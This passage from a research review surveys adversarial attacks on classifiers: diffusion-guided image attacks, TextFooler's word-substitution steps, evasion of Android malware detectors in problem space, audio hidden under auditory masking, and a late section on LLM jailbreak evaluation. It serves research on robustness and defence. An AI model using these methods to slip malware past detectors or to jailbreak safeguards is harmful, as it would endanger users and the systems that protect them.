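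Under the rules, paid human reviewers check whether submitted images are valid, but each team may submit only ten a day, so the attacker's search still has to rely on an automatic substitute for their judgment.

### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models. During training, a program adds noise to real images in many small steps, and the model learns to reverse each step. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, often following a text description.

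An attacker can intervene at several points in a generative model's process. *SD-NAE* (Lin et al., 2023) adjusts the numbers that represent the class name in the text prompt. *ScoreAdv* (2025) runs each denoising step as usual, then nudges the result to raise the classifier's score for the target label. *VENOM* (2025) can start from noise to create a new image, or from a reference photograph to edit it.

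Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, derive the nudge from a single objective. They treat the attack as drawing an image x′ at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−c · f(x′, t)) · p(x′ | x).

The first factor is large when the classifier confidently gives x′ the target label t, because the loss f is then small. The constant c sets the weight of this factor. The second factor is large when x′ resembles the original x. If p is a bell curve centred on x, its logarithm is the negative squared L2 distance, scaled by a constant, so the objective becomes an ordinary norm penalty. Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a diffusion model that they fine-tune on the single photograph x to produce variations of it.

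At each of T denoising steps, the model proposes an average next image μ and a spread Σ. The attack shifts the average to

μ + (c/T) · Σ · g,

where g is the direction that lowers f on a rough estimate of the finished image. Only the fine-tuned model holds the meaning in place. The method is slow, since the attacker has to fine-tune a model for every photograph.

### An adversarial image from a sentence

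Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from a sentence such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". Their method, InSUR, tries to

find x′ in S(Text) such that F(x′) is in A(Text).

S(Text) is the set of images that fit the sentence, and A(Text) is the set of labels that would be wrong for that sentence. Neither S(Text) nor the human visual system Ω has a formula. The attacker also cannot see the target classifiers, so they attack a substitute.

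Hu and colleagues identify a weakness in each of two earlier approaches. SD-NAE computes gradients back through the entire chain of denoising steps, which is slow and can fool the diffusion model as well as the classifier, so that the image no longer matches the text. Other attacks alter the partly denoised image at each step, but a change that fools a classifier on that noisy image may not fool it on the finished one.

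InSUR therefore previews the finished image. From the current noisy image x_t, it jumps to the end in a few large denoising steps, between one and four, and calls the rough result g(x_t). It then adjusts x_t to maximise

L(F(g(x_t))),

takes one ordinary denoising step, and repeats. With one substitute classifier, the preview raised the success rate from 43.3 to 60.1 per cent.

The attack tries to preserve the meaning in two ways. It uses the text to guide every denoising step, and it runs a second, unattacked denoising process from the same point and keeps the L2 distance between the two below ε. This is again a norm constraint, but it applies during sampling and measures distance from an image the model would have generated without the attack.

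For scoring, the generator must also pair each adversarial image with a similar, non-adversarial one as evidence that it followed the sentence. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the non-adversarial image correctly and the adversarial one wrongly. Hu and colleagues divide the success rate by the classifier's accuracy on the non-adversarial images. They measure each pair's similarity with LPIPS and a multi-scale version of SSIM. In one test, they use broad labels so that classifying a great white shark as a tiger shark doesn't count as an error.

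The table shows average success over six classifiers, including ResNet-50, which is also the substitute. MI-FGSM is an additive attack, and AdvDiff is an earlier diffusion attack.

| Attack | Success, exact labels | Success, broad labels | LPIPS, broad labels | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.5% | 22.8% | 0.198 | 1.4 |
| AdvDiff | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.011 | 19.6 |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% | 0.308 | 24.4 |
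| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.043 | 3.1 |
| InSUR | 62.0% | 47.9% | 0.033 | 7.3 |

When the attacks also applied random transformations to the substitute model's inputs, MI-FGSM succeeded more often than InSUR on broad labels (63.7 against 57.4 per cent), but its LPIPS was more than four times as high.

Hu and colleagues also generated three-dimensional objects. ResNet-50 recognised only 21.5 per cent of the ordinary ones and 2.8 per cent of the adversarial ones, so most of the failures on adversarial objects come from the 3D generator rather than the attack. In a small test, vision-language models had to choose between a police car, an ambulance, a taxi and a school bus. The attack succeeded 35.1 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22.2 per cent of the time on the older LLaVA-1.5-7B.

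Pairing each adversarial image with a companion makes the evaluation more convincing than scoring a single image, because judging whether two similar pictures differ locally takes less understanding than judging what one picture shows. But the evaluation uses classifiers to check whether the companion shows the right object, and LPIPS and SSIM to measure whether the adversarial image still resembles it. In tests by Sharif and colleagues, two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, so a high average score can't establish that each adversarial image of a canoe still shows a canoe. Hu and colleagues warn that judging the images with another network, such as CLIP, would be reliable only where that network is robust.

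### Realistic images of another class

All these attacks assume that a realistic image keeps its intended meaning, which can be wrong. Suppose one number in a generator's code controls how far the top of a handwritten 1 bends to the left. At 0 the generator draws a 1, at 1 it draws a 7, and every value between them gives a plausible pen stroke. Most people switch from "1" to "7" at 0.5. If the classifier switches at 0.4, the images between 0.4 and 0.5 are adversarial, because people still see a 1. If it switches at 0.6, people already see a 7 in the images it labels "7", but these images still meet the formula's definition of success because the intended label is 1.

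Swain and colleagues call such images invalid and found that three of four earlier attacks on latent codes had not dealt with them. To avoid them, they train the encoder to place the codes of different classes far apart, so that a small change to a code is less likely to move it into another class.

Selecting generated images that fool the classifier raises the share whose intended label is wrong. Suppose a generator draws 10,000 digits and gets 100 wrong. The classifier labels those 100 correctly but misreads 1 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 99 images. The generator is 99 per cent accurate, yet it is wrong in just over half of the 199 images where the classifier disagrees with the intended label. Song and colleagues argue that, under some strong assumptions, the classifier is more likely to be wrong, and their human labels support this. Still, between 9 and 16 per cent of their images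 failed that human check. *Defuse* (2021) found a milder sign of the same effect, with people agreeing slightly less about generated images that a model got wrong.

Robust classifiers add a further difficulty, because attacks on them tend to move the image towards really being the target class. Zhang and colleagues drew images using only the first factor of their objective, which rewards the target label and ignores the original. With an ordinary digit classifier they got indistinct shapes, but with an adversarially trained one they got clear digits of the target class. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, shows the same effect on the contest's task. Attacks on its robust network put visible features of birds into pictures of bicycles, and vice versa.

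*AdvDiffuser* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a success rate of nearly 100 per cent against the most robust models on RobustBench. This result warrants caution because the paper's evidence of similarity is LPIPS, SSIM and a statistic that compares sets of images, and none of these can show how many of the images still belong to their original class.

Two other human checks found that most altered images kept their class. In one, Zhang and colleagues tuned each attack so that about 90 per cent of its images would keep their class, then asked five people to label 1,800 altered digits per attack. The class was preserved in 92.6 per cent of digits altered by the researchers' own method, 90.1 per cent of those warped by stAdv and 88.4 per cent of those altered by projected gradient descent. At these similar rates, the researchers' method fooled an adversarially trained network every time,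 partly because it discards failed attempts, while the other two succeeded on less than 30 per cent of digits. Matching attacks by the share of images that people still recognise is fairer than limiting each attack by a different measure of change.

*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) used StyleGAN, a GAN with separate controls for overall style and fine detail, to make 4,800 adversarial pictures of ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object. At least two of three workers gave the intended label to 98.7 per cent of the images with altered style and 99.7 per cent of those with altered detail. These rates are higher than Song's, probably because people are less likely to confuse two kinds of scene than a 1 and a 7. Neither study covers ImageNet, where many classes are closely related animals.

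Zhang and colleagues tested whether people notice the edits on ImageNet. They showed people an original image and its altered copy and asked which one a computer had modified. People wrongly chose the original 25 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on c, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Fazlija and colleagues later tested this attack and two other diffusion attacks, using the same robust ResNet-50 and −2 to +2 rating scale as for the colour attacks.

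| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

All three gaps are again far above the limit of 0.2 that Fazlija and colleagues set. Yet *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on stopping vision-language models from working out where a photograph was taken, describes diffusion-based changes as imperceptible. ACA also may not preserve the image's meaning, since its outputs are new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form. The ratings don't show whether people could still name that object.

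As with the colour attacks, automatic measures predicted these ratings poorly. People rated the images from Zhang's attack as the most real of the six attacks tested, but a score combining eight automatic measures ranked the attack second from last. The correlation between people's ratings and the measure that agreed best with them overall rarely exceeded 0.3, and was close to zero for Zhang's attack and ACA. Given the same rating task, GPT-4o correctly labelled 95.8 per cent of the real photographs as real but only 29.5 per cent of the images from Zhang's attack as modified.

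## Text, malware and sound

A pixel can become one brightness step lighter without changing what a picture shows. Text allows no such small change, because an attacker either replaces a word or leaves it alone. A program is a string of numbers, but altering one of them may stop it from running. Sound recordings allow small numerical changes, though whether people hear a change depends on both its size and the sounds around it.

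### Searching for substitute words

Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Adding a small perturbation to an embedding usually produces a point that matches no word. Attacks on text therefore mostly search through lists of possible replacements, and θ in the general template is the choice of which words to replace and with what.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced a widely studied attack of this kind called TextFooler. It looks for a text X′ such that

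F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε.

A separate network turns each text into a single embedding. Sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The attacker needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its internals.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop.
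2. Take the highest-ranked word, skipping words such as "the" and "none", and list up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if Sim falls below ε.
5. If any candidate changes the label, use the one that keeps Sim highest and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and move on to the next word.

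Suppose a classifier is 95 per cent confident that "a riveting film" is positive. Its confidence falls to 60 per cent without "riveting" and to 94 per cent without "film", so the attack changes "riveting" first.

The main target was BERT, a 2018 language model that Jin and colleagues trained further to classify texts. On single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler cut its accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent by changing about one word in six. On full reviews, averaging 215 words, it cut accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent by changing 6 per cent of the words, and needed about 1,100 queries per review. When Jin and colleagues skipped the ranking step and replaced the same share of words, picked at random, accuracy on the single sentences fell only to 68.3 per cent.

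The similarity filter made the attack slightly harder and the results more sensible. TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot" with the filter and to "melrose mise" without it.

### From "powerful" to "pompous"

One of the film-review sentences praises a story "powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". TextFooler changed "powerful" to "pompous" and "intrigue" to "plots". BERT had classified the original as positive with 99.1 per cent confidence, and it classified the altered sentence as negative with 59.2 per cent confidence. "Powerful" and "pompous" are close enough in the embedding space to pass the filter, but the substitution turns praise into criticism, so many readers would agree with the new label.

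One reviewer advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" made BERT label this negative comment positive. The change makes the grammar a little odd but leaves the opinion the same, so the positive label is plainly wrong.

Whether a substitution preserves the correct answer also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. If a kid in a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely affect the sentiment of a film review, but here it changes the correct answer.

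### What readers make of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues had two people judge 100 altered film-review sentences. The judges' labels for the altered and original sentences agreed 92 per cent of the time, and the average similarity rating was 0.91 out of 1.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) by asking people whether the changes preserved the meaning, rather than whether the sentences were similar. They argue that people call two sentences "similar" when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. Participants rated their agreement that the meaning was preserved from 1 to 5, and the standard was an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. Texts from the genetic algorithm in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which searches for substitutions,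 averaged 2.70.

Morris and colleagues distinguish four constraints on altered text: keeping the original meaning, using correct grammar, limiting how many characters change, and not arousing suspicion. An attacker may need to meet only some of them. For example, someone who distributes an illegal PDF, like the pirate streaming a boxing match, doesn't need to avoid suspicion. TextFooler is supposed to meet all four, but a grammar checker found that half of its altered texts had more errors than the originals. People who saw a mixture of original and altered sentences correctly identified which were which 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

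Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter limits, without changing the search. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the original and replacement words and at least 0.98 between the original and altered texts, and they rejected any change that introduced an error the grammar checker could detect.

| Texts (all classified by BERT) | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits |
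|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on film-review sentences from 10.6 to 52.9 per cent, while removing the grammar check raised it by only one percentage point.

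Most of TextFooler's original success therefore depended on limits too loose to preserve meaning reliably. But a threshold chosen from average ratings also rejects some harmless substitutions, so more than one attack in ten may have been valid. The attack could only swap single words, so the low figures don't show that BERT was robust to rewording in general.

Loose limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack, but when Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often (12.0 against 10.6 per cent under the stricter limits), though it needed many more queries. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation of several attacks, also found that most of them fooled classifiers but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label.

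The largest of these human studies is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks. People correctly labelled 88.8 per cent of the originals and 71.9 per cent of the altered texts. Accuracy on the altered texts ranged from 87.5 to 55.4 per cent depending on the attack, and the lowest figure is barely better than guessing between "positive" and "negative". People suspected a computer had altered 60.3 per cent of the adversarial texts and 21.4 per cent of the originals.

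TextFooler scored fairly well on preserving labels in this study, at 85.9 per cent, but averaged only 2.47 out of 4 on preserving meaning. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive. Preserving the label may be enough to show that a sentiment classifier has made an error, but someone who wants to get a particular false story past a filter also has to preserve the story.

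Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of words changed and whether people still gave the correct label. Several good synonyms may leave a review's meaning intact, but one badly chosen word can reverse it. A limit on the number of changed words, the nearest equivalent of an L0 limit, therefore does not reliably preserve the label. They tested only short English reviews, so longer or more formal texts might give different results.

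### Language models that rewrite and judge

Newer attacks can use a language model to rewrite a whole passage. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared this with rewriting by people. The target was a classifier that labels personal stories as true or invented with 78 per cent accuracy. People and an open model, Llama 3.3, had up to ten tries to reverse the label on a story while keeping its meaning, grammar and approximate length. After each try, they received the classifier's new label and its confidence.

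| Rewriter | Invented story judged true | True story judged invented |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |

The researchers' analysis suggests that Llama made much the same changes in both directions, and that the classifier treated these changes as signs of truth. People used specific cues to deception more. Jin and colleagues had seen a similar imbalance when they used TextFooler against a fake-news detector. It was easy to make the detector reject real articles but much harder to make it accept fake ones. A single success rate can obscure such a difference, and an attacker usually needs only one direction.

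To check whether the rewrites kept the meaning, 349 other people rated how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. Llama's versions scored no worse than the originals, but the human versions did, so Pfründer and colleagues excluded the 70 lowest-rated human versions, almost a quarter of them. This test is fairly lenient, since a rewriter could change any detail the summary left out. In a smaller study, *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), three annotators compared original abstracts of scientific papers with versions rewritten to sway an AI reviewer, and found that the rewritten versions preserved the meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrases.

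Attackers can also use a language model to enforce similarity. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one model scores each altered sentence from 1 to 10 for similarity to the original, and the attacker sets the minimum score. A higher minimum keeps the altered sentences closer to the originals but can lower the success rate, as a smaller ε does for images.

Such a judge can miss a change in the strength of an opinion, such as the difference between "powerful" and a fainter compliment. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) took edited reviews that two language models had accepted and planted one known error in each. When the error made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, one of the judges, gpt-oss-120b, still accepted 58 to 68 per cent of the texts, although it had proposed the changes itself. When both judges had to accept a text, at most 18 per cent passed.

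Checking that the label is still correct can also change which attack looks strongest. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested Jev, a current decision model, with many text attacks. On one set of texts, TextFooler had a higher raw success rate than DeepWordBug, which misspells words, but did substantially worse when the researchers counted only texts whose correct answer had stayed the same. Even by this stricter count, the attacks together caused more errors than ordinary paraphrasing on every set of texts.

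### Features and working programs

A malware detector usually converts a program z into a list of features, x = φ(z), and analyzes those features rather than the program itself. In DREBIN, an Android malware detector from 2014, each feature records whether an app contains a certain component, such as a permission or a web address.

An attacker can treat the feature list x like an image and calculate a change δ that makes the detector classify x + δ as harmless. But x + δ is only a list of numbers, and the attacker needs a program. Many programs can share the same feature list, and some lists match no working program. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of possible lists the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. They argue that an attack in the problem space has to specify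 four things.

- Available transformations: the changes that the attacker can actually make to the object.
- Preserved semantics: what must stay the same, which for malware is its harmful behaviour. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so the definition relies on a set of tests that both versions must pass.
- Plausibility: whether the result looks like an ordinary object of its kind to a person who inspects it.
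- Robustness to preprocessing: whether the change survives routine processing that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of unused code or the compression of an image.

Meeting these conditions often changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η. If T is the whole sequence of changes, the detector receives

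φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features it finds and flags any app with a total above zero. An app scores 1.0, and the attacker calculates that adding a feature with a weight of −1.2 would lower the score to −0.2. But the app also needs supporting components for that feature to work, and these add 0.5. The real score is 0.3, so the detector still flags the app. In other cases, these side effects may help the attacker. For software, it is generally impossible to calculate the exact effect in advance.

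Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if an attack on its features exists. They also prove that an attack on the features is sufficient if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change in a real object. Images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately. Software generally doesn't, so a successful attack on a program's features does not show that anyone could build the corresponding program.

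The researchers tested their own attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The attacker had full knowledge of the target detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. Against each detector, the attack succeeded with every malicious app the detector had originally caught, except those on which the research software crashed. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds. The researchers designed the changes to preserve each app's behaviour and checked that the altered apps would install and start, but did not test every function.

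Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading DREBIN, but the modified apps looked about as ordinary by measures such as app size. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, which is how Sec-SVM had been evaluated, overestimates the protection it gives. A large distance in the feature space may correspond to a modest change in the program.

These detectors and apps are old, and a 100 per cent success rate is not guaranteed. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a given program may have no working variant that evades a given detector, in which case no search can succeed. The four conditions are still used, for example in *REPLICANT* (2026). A malware-detection contest described in *DeepTrust* (2025) has separate tracks for the two kinds of attack. One allows direct changes to up to 100 features, and the other tests detectors on altered apps.

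### Noise that louder sounds hide

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second for speech, so an attacker can add a perturbation to it just as they would to an image. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner used perturbations with an L∞ limit to make a speech-recognition system transcribe recordings as any sentence they chose. The added noise was quiet but audible, because an L∞ limit allows as much noise in a pause as in a loud word.

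*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) replaced the norm with a limit based on auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses the same effect. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had already used masking against an older type of recogniser.

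Qin and colleagues split the recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second and measured the loudness at each frequency k. From the loudest peaks, they calculated a masking threshold θ(k), the level below which an added sound should be inaudible. If p(k) is the loudness of the perturbation and t is the sentence the attacker wants, the attack minimises

L(F(x + δ), t) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).

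The second term penalises only the part of the perturbation that rises above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 decibels at one frequency, close to a loud vowel sound, and 10 decibels at another. A perturbation of 30 decibels at both exceeds the threshold by 20 decibels at the second, so the average penalty over the two frequencies is 10. A perturbation of 45 decibels at the first and 5 at the second has no penalty, although its loudest part is 15 decibels louder.

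Minimising both terms from the start proved difficult, so the attack first finds a small perturbation under an ordinary L∞ limit, then drops that limit and pushes the perturbation below the masking threshold. In this second stage, α increases while the attack is succeeding and decreases when it fails.

With full access to the Lingvo speech recogniser, Qin and colleagues made it output the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings. They then ran three listening tests on 100 of the recordings, with 77 people who passed the attention checks. Listeners wore headphones and could replay the clips.

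| Listeners' answer | Baseline | L∞ attack of 2018 | Masking attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single clip contains noise | 19% (clean clips) | 66% | 23% |
| The clean clip sounds more natural than the altered one | 50% (guessing) | 82% | 66% |
| The clean and altered clips are identical | 85% (identical clips) | 24% | 76% |

For listeners who heard a clip alone, the difference between 23 and 19 per cent was not statistically significant. When listeners could compare the clip with the original, they sometimes noticed the change. The masking attack therefore suits an attacker whose listeners never hear the original, but its results are not strictly indistinguishable from the original.

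The hidden noise also stopped working when Qin and colleagues simulated playing the clips in a room with echoes. None of the clips produced the chosen sentence. They then optimised the perturbation over many simulated rooms, which raised the success rate to about 50 per cent in new simulated rooms. But listeners now heard noise in 83 per cent of the clips, compared with 6 per cent of clean clips in the same test.

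More recent work treats the masking threshold as an adjustable limit. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by up to 40 decibels, depending on the setting, and adds an L2 limit. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) again uses masking as a weighted penalty, and moves from simulated rooms to a real one, with a portable loudspeaker and a laptop's microphone.

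### Meaning, function and what people hear

| Kind of input | What must stay the same | Check during the search | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Meaning | Similarity of embeddings, grammar rules, a language model's score | A near-synonym that reverses or weakens an opinion |
| Software | Function | Changes designed to be harmless, tests of the altered program | Behaviour that no test covers |
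| Sound | What a listener hears | Masking threshold | Slight differences from the original |

A program's function is the easiest of the three to define without asking people, because a computer can run the program. A text's meaning is the hardest, and the automatic checks for it have the clearest record of failure. For sound, the masking threshold is also an automatic substitute for human judgement, but it is based on hearing experiments and describes a much narrower ability than understanding a sentence.

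Pierazzi and colleagues observe that in typical attacks on images and sound, a single limit on the perturbation both preserves the content and keeps the result plausible. With text and software, an attacker may achieve one without the other. A clumsy paraphrase can keep the original meaning and still look suspicious, and an altered program can still work while containing code that no programmer would write.

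Attackers can treat sound this way too, if they preserve the words instead of the recording. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters a set of speech features and uses a neural network to rebuild the audio from them. The rebuilt audio misleads several versions of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, but people transcribed it with a word error rate of only 5.47 per cent. The words remained intelligible, though a listener who knew the speaker might still notice a change in the voice.

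## Which transformation suits which attacker

What an attacker has to preserve depends on who else will see or hear the input, and on what those people want. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers on this basis. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed the same attacker, who receives a random example and may make only changes that are small in an Lp norm. These papers rarely discussed a real system such an attacker might want to fool.

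### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues call the set of inputs an attacker may submit the action space, and they distinguish five.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast |
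| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks real to a person | A banned visitor passing cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A stolen phone that unlocks by face |

In the first two rows, the attacker does not choose the starting point. Someone pirating a boxing match has to stream that match, but can alter it heavily. Real pirates re-film a television screen or hide films inside 360-degree videos. A spammer can write an advertisement from scratch, and often makes it a picture to avoid filters that read text. The spammer has no original, so a limit on the distance from one makes no sense.

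In the face-recognition example, the attackers' options depend on who is watching. Several people are banned from a building, and cameras compare every visitor with their photographs. Guards don't know the banned faces, but they watch for odd behaviour and make sure that faces stay visible. Any member of the group may try to enter in any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without guards, they could wear anything. The thief with the stolen phone can likewise hold anything up to the camera, because nobody is watching.

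*A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) pairs three of these categories with transformations: indistinguishable changes with norm-bounded noise, content-preserving changes with recolouring and spatial warps, and unconstrained inputs with images generated from scratch. This is a reasonable guide, but norm-bounded noise is the most heavily studied transformation, and indistinguishable changes are the one category without an example. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product, service or system in which an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. A subtle change often helps, because it makes an attack easier to deny and slower to discover. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can usually try a visible one or start from a different input.

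They also tested how much an attacker gains by preserving only the content. Their target was Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network, then the strongest defence against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Changing only background pixels, away from the pen strokes, reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random position and angle also worked well. The attacker needed a median of six queries to find an error and no knowledge of the network.

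### Cheaper ways to the same end

Papers on small perturbations often give the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues question why someone who wanted to cause a crash would take this trouble when they could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works on every car, from every angle and in any light, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing one anyway. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

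Other common examples have similar problems. A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a wrongly fined motorist may contest the ticket, and a person will then look at the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs defeats the human reviewer too. Someone impersonating an employee at a guarded door would prefer a good prosthetic mask to patterned glasses that fool only the camera, because the mask might also fool the guard.

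The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest robust accuracy under L∞ misclassifies 6.4 per cent of unaltered images, so an attacker free to submit any photograph would need about 16 tries on average. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier, because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

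Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his colleagues on this point in a separate passage. He argues that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. An image made with the fast gradient sign method would almost never occur by chance, but an attacker can produce one on demand. His argument is strongest when the attacker needs a particular input to fail, as when a pirate needs to get a specific broadcast past the filter.

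### Norm bounds as a minimum test

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded attacks do not match real threats well, but defend them as a test. They argue that a model that fails is almost certainly vulnerable to more realistic attackers too, although passing does not prove that it is safe from them. The test is also precise enough for researchers to compare defences and to prove a claim wrong.

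This inference holds only if the realistic attacker has at least as much freedom as the attacker in the test. The pirate does, because anyone who can crop and re-film a broadcast can also add faint noise to it. But the phone thief can't set individual pixels and probably doesn't know the network's weights, so a phone could fail the norm test and still resist every thief.

Such a test also has uses beyond security, and these don't require a plausible attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, whereas a search for the worst case might find it. They also treat robustness as a measure of how far machine perception still differs from human perception.

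Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the norm problem as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions came from training directly against the norm and did not carry over. For example, L∞ training did not protect networks from rotation.

Dropping the norm also has drawbacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models has become harder to assess, partly because its attackers have no limits. They describe the norm ball as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, but one that allowed numerical comparisons. They mainly contrast this with jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content its developer has forbidden.

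An image attack must limit how much it changes the image because the correct answer depends on the input. A jailbreak has no original whose meaning the attacker must keep, since the model should never give bomb-making instructions, whatever the prompt. Attackers may therefore use role play, very long inputs or strings of gibberish, and some researchers also let them retrain the model. However, some successes are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user typed in, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

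The lack of limits also makes automatic search less effective. It usually finds stronger attacks than a person can when changes to an image are norm-bounded, but Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks on language models than automatic methods did. A defence that survives an automatic search may therefore have faced only a weak attacker, so researchers can't easily tell whether a newer defence is better.

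Rando and colleagues discuss the reply that real attackers never had limits and researchers are finally studying the real problem. They accept that showing a serious vulnerability is worthwhile even when nobody can define it exactly. For scientific progress, however, they recommend narrower problems with formal limits, and they ask researchers to state in each paper which of the two purposes it serves. They object to researchers treating realistic attacks as measurements of progress. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar recommendation seven years earlier, but they were warning against the opposite mistake of presenting precise tests as security.

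### Transformations that an attack must survive

An attacker who puts a printed object in front of a camera doesn't control every transformation of the image, because the angle, distance and lighting vary from one photograph to the next. Li and colleagues give this variation as a main reason why physical attacks are harder than attacks on image files.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) deal with this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by a method called expectation over transformation. An ordinary targeted attack looks for the altered image x′ that maximises the model's confidence in a chosen wrong label t:

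maximise log P(t | x′), while D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

But the model never receives x′. It receives g(x′), where g is whatever the camera and the surroundings do to the image. The attacker can't know g in advance but can describe the range of likely cases, for example rotations of up to 20 degrees in bright or dim light. The attack then maximises the average over that range:

maximise E_g[log P(t | g(x′))], while E_g[D(g(x), g(x′))] ≤ ε.

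E_g means the average over random draws of g. The limit also applies after the transformation, because people see the object under the same conditions as the camera. To follow the slope, the attacker uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E_g[log P(t | g(x′))] = E_g[∇log P(t | g(x′))].

At each step, the attacker draws a batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves x′ in the average direction.

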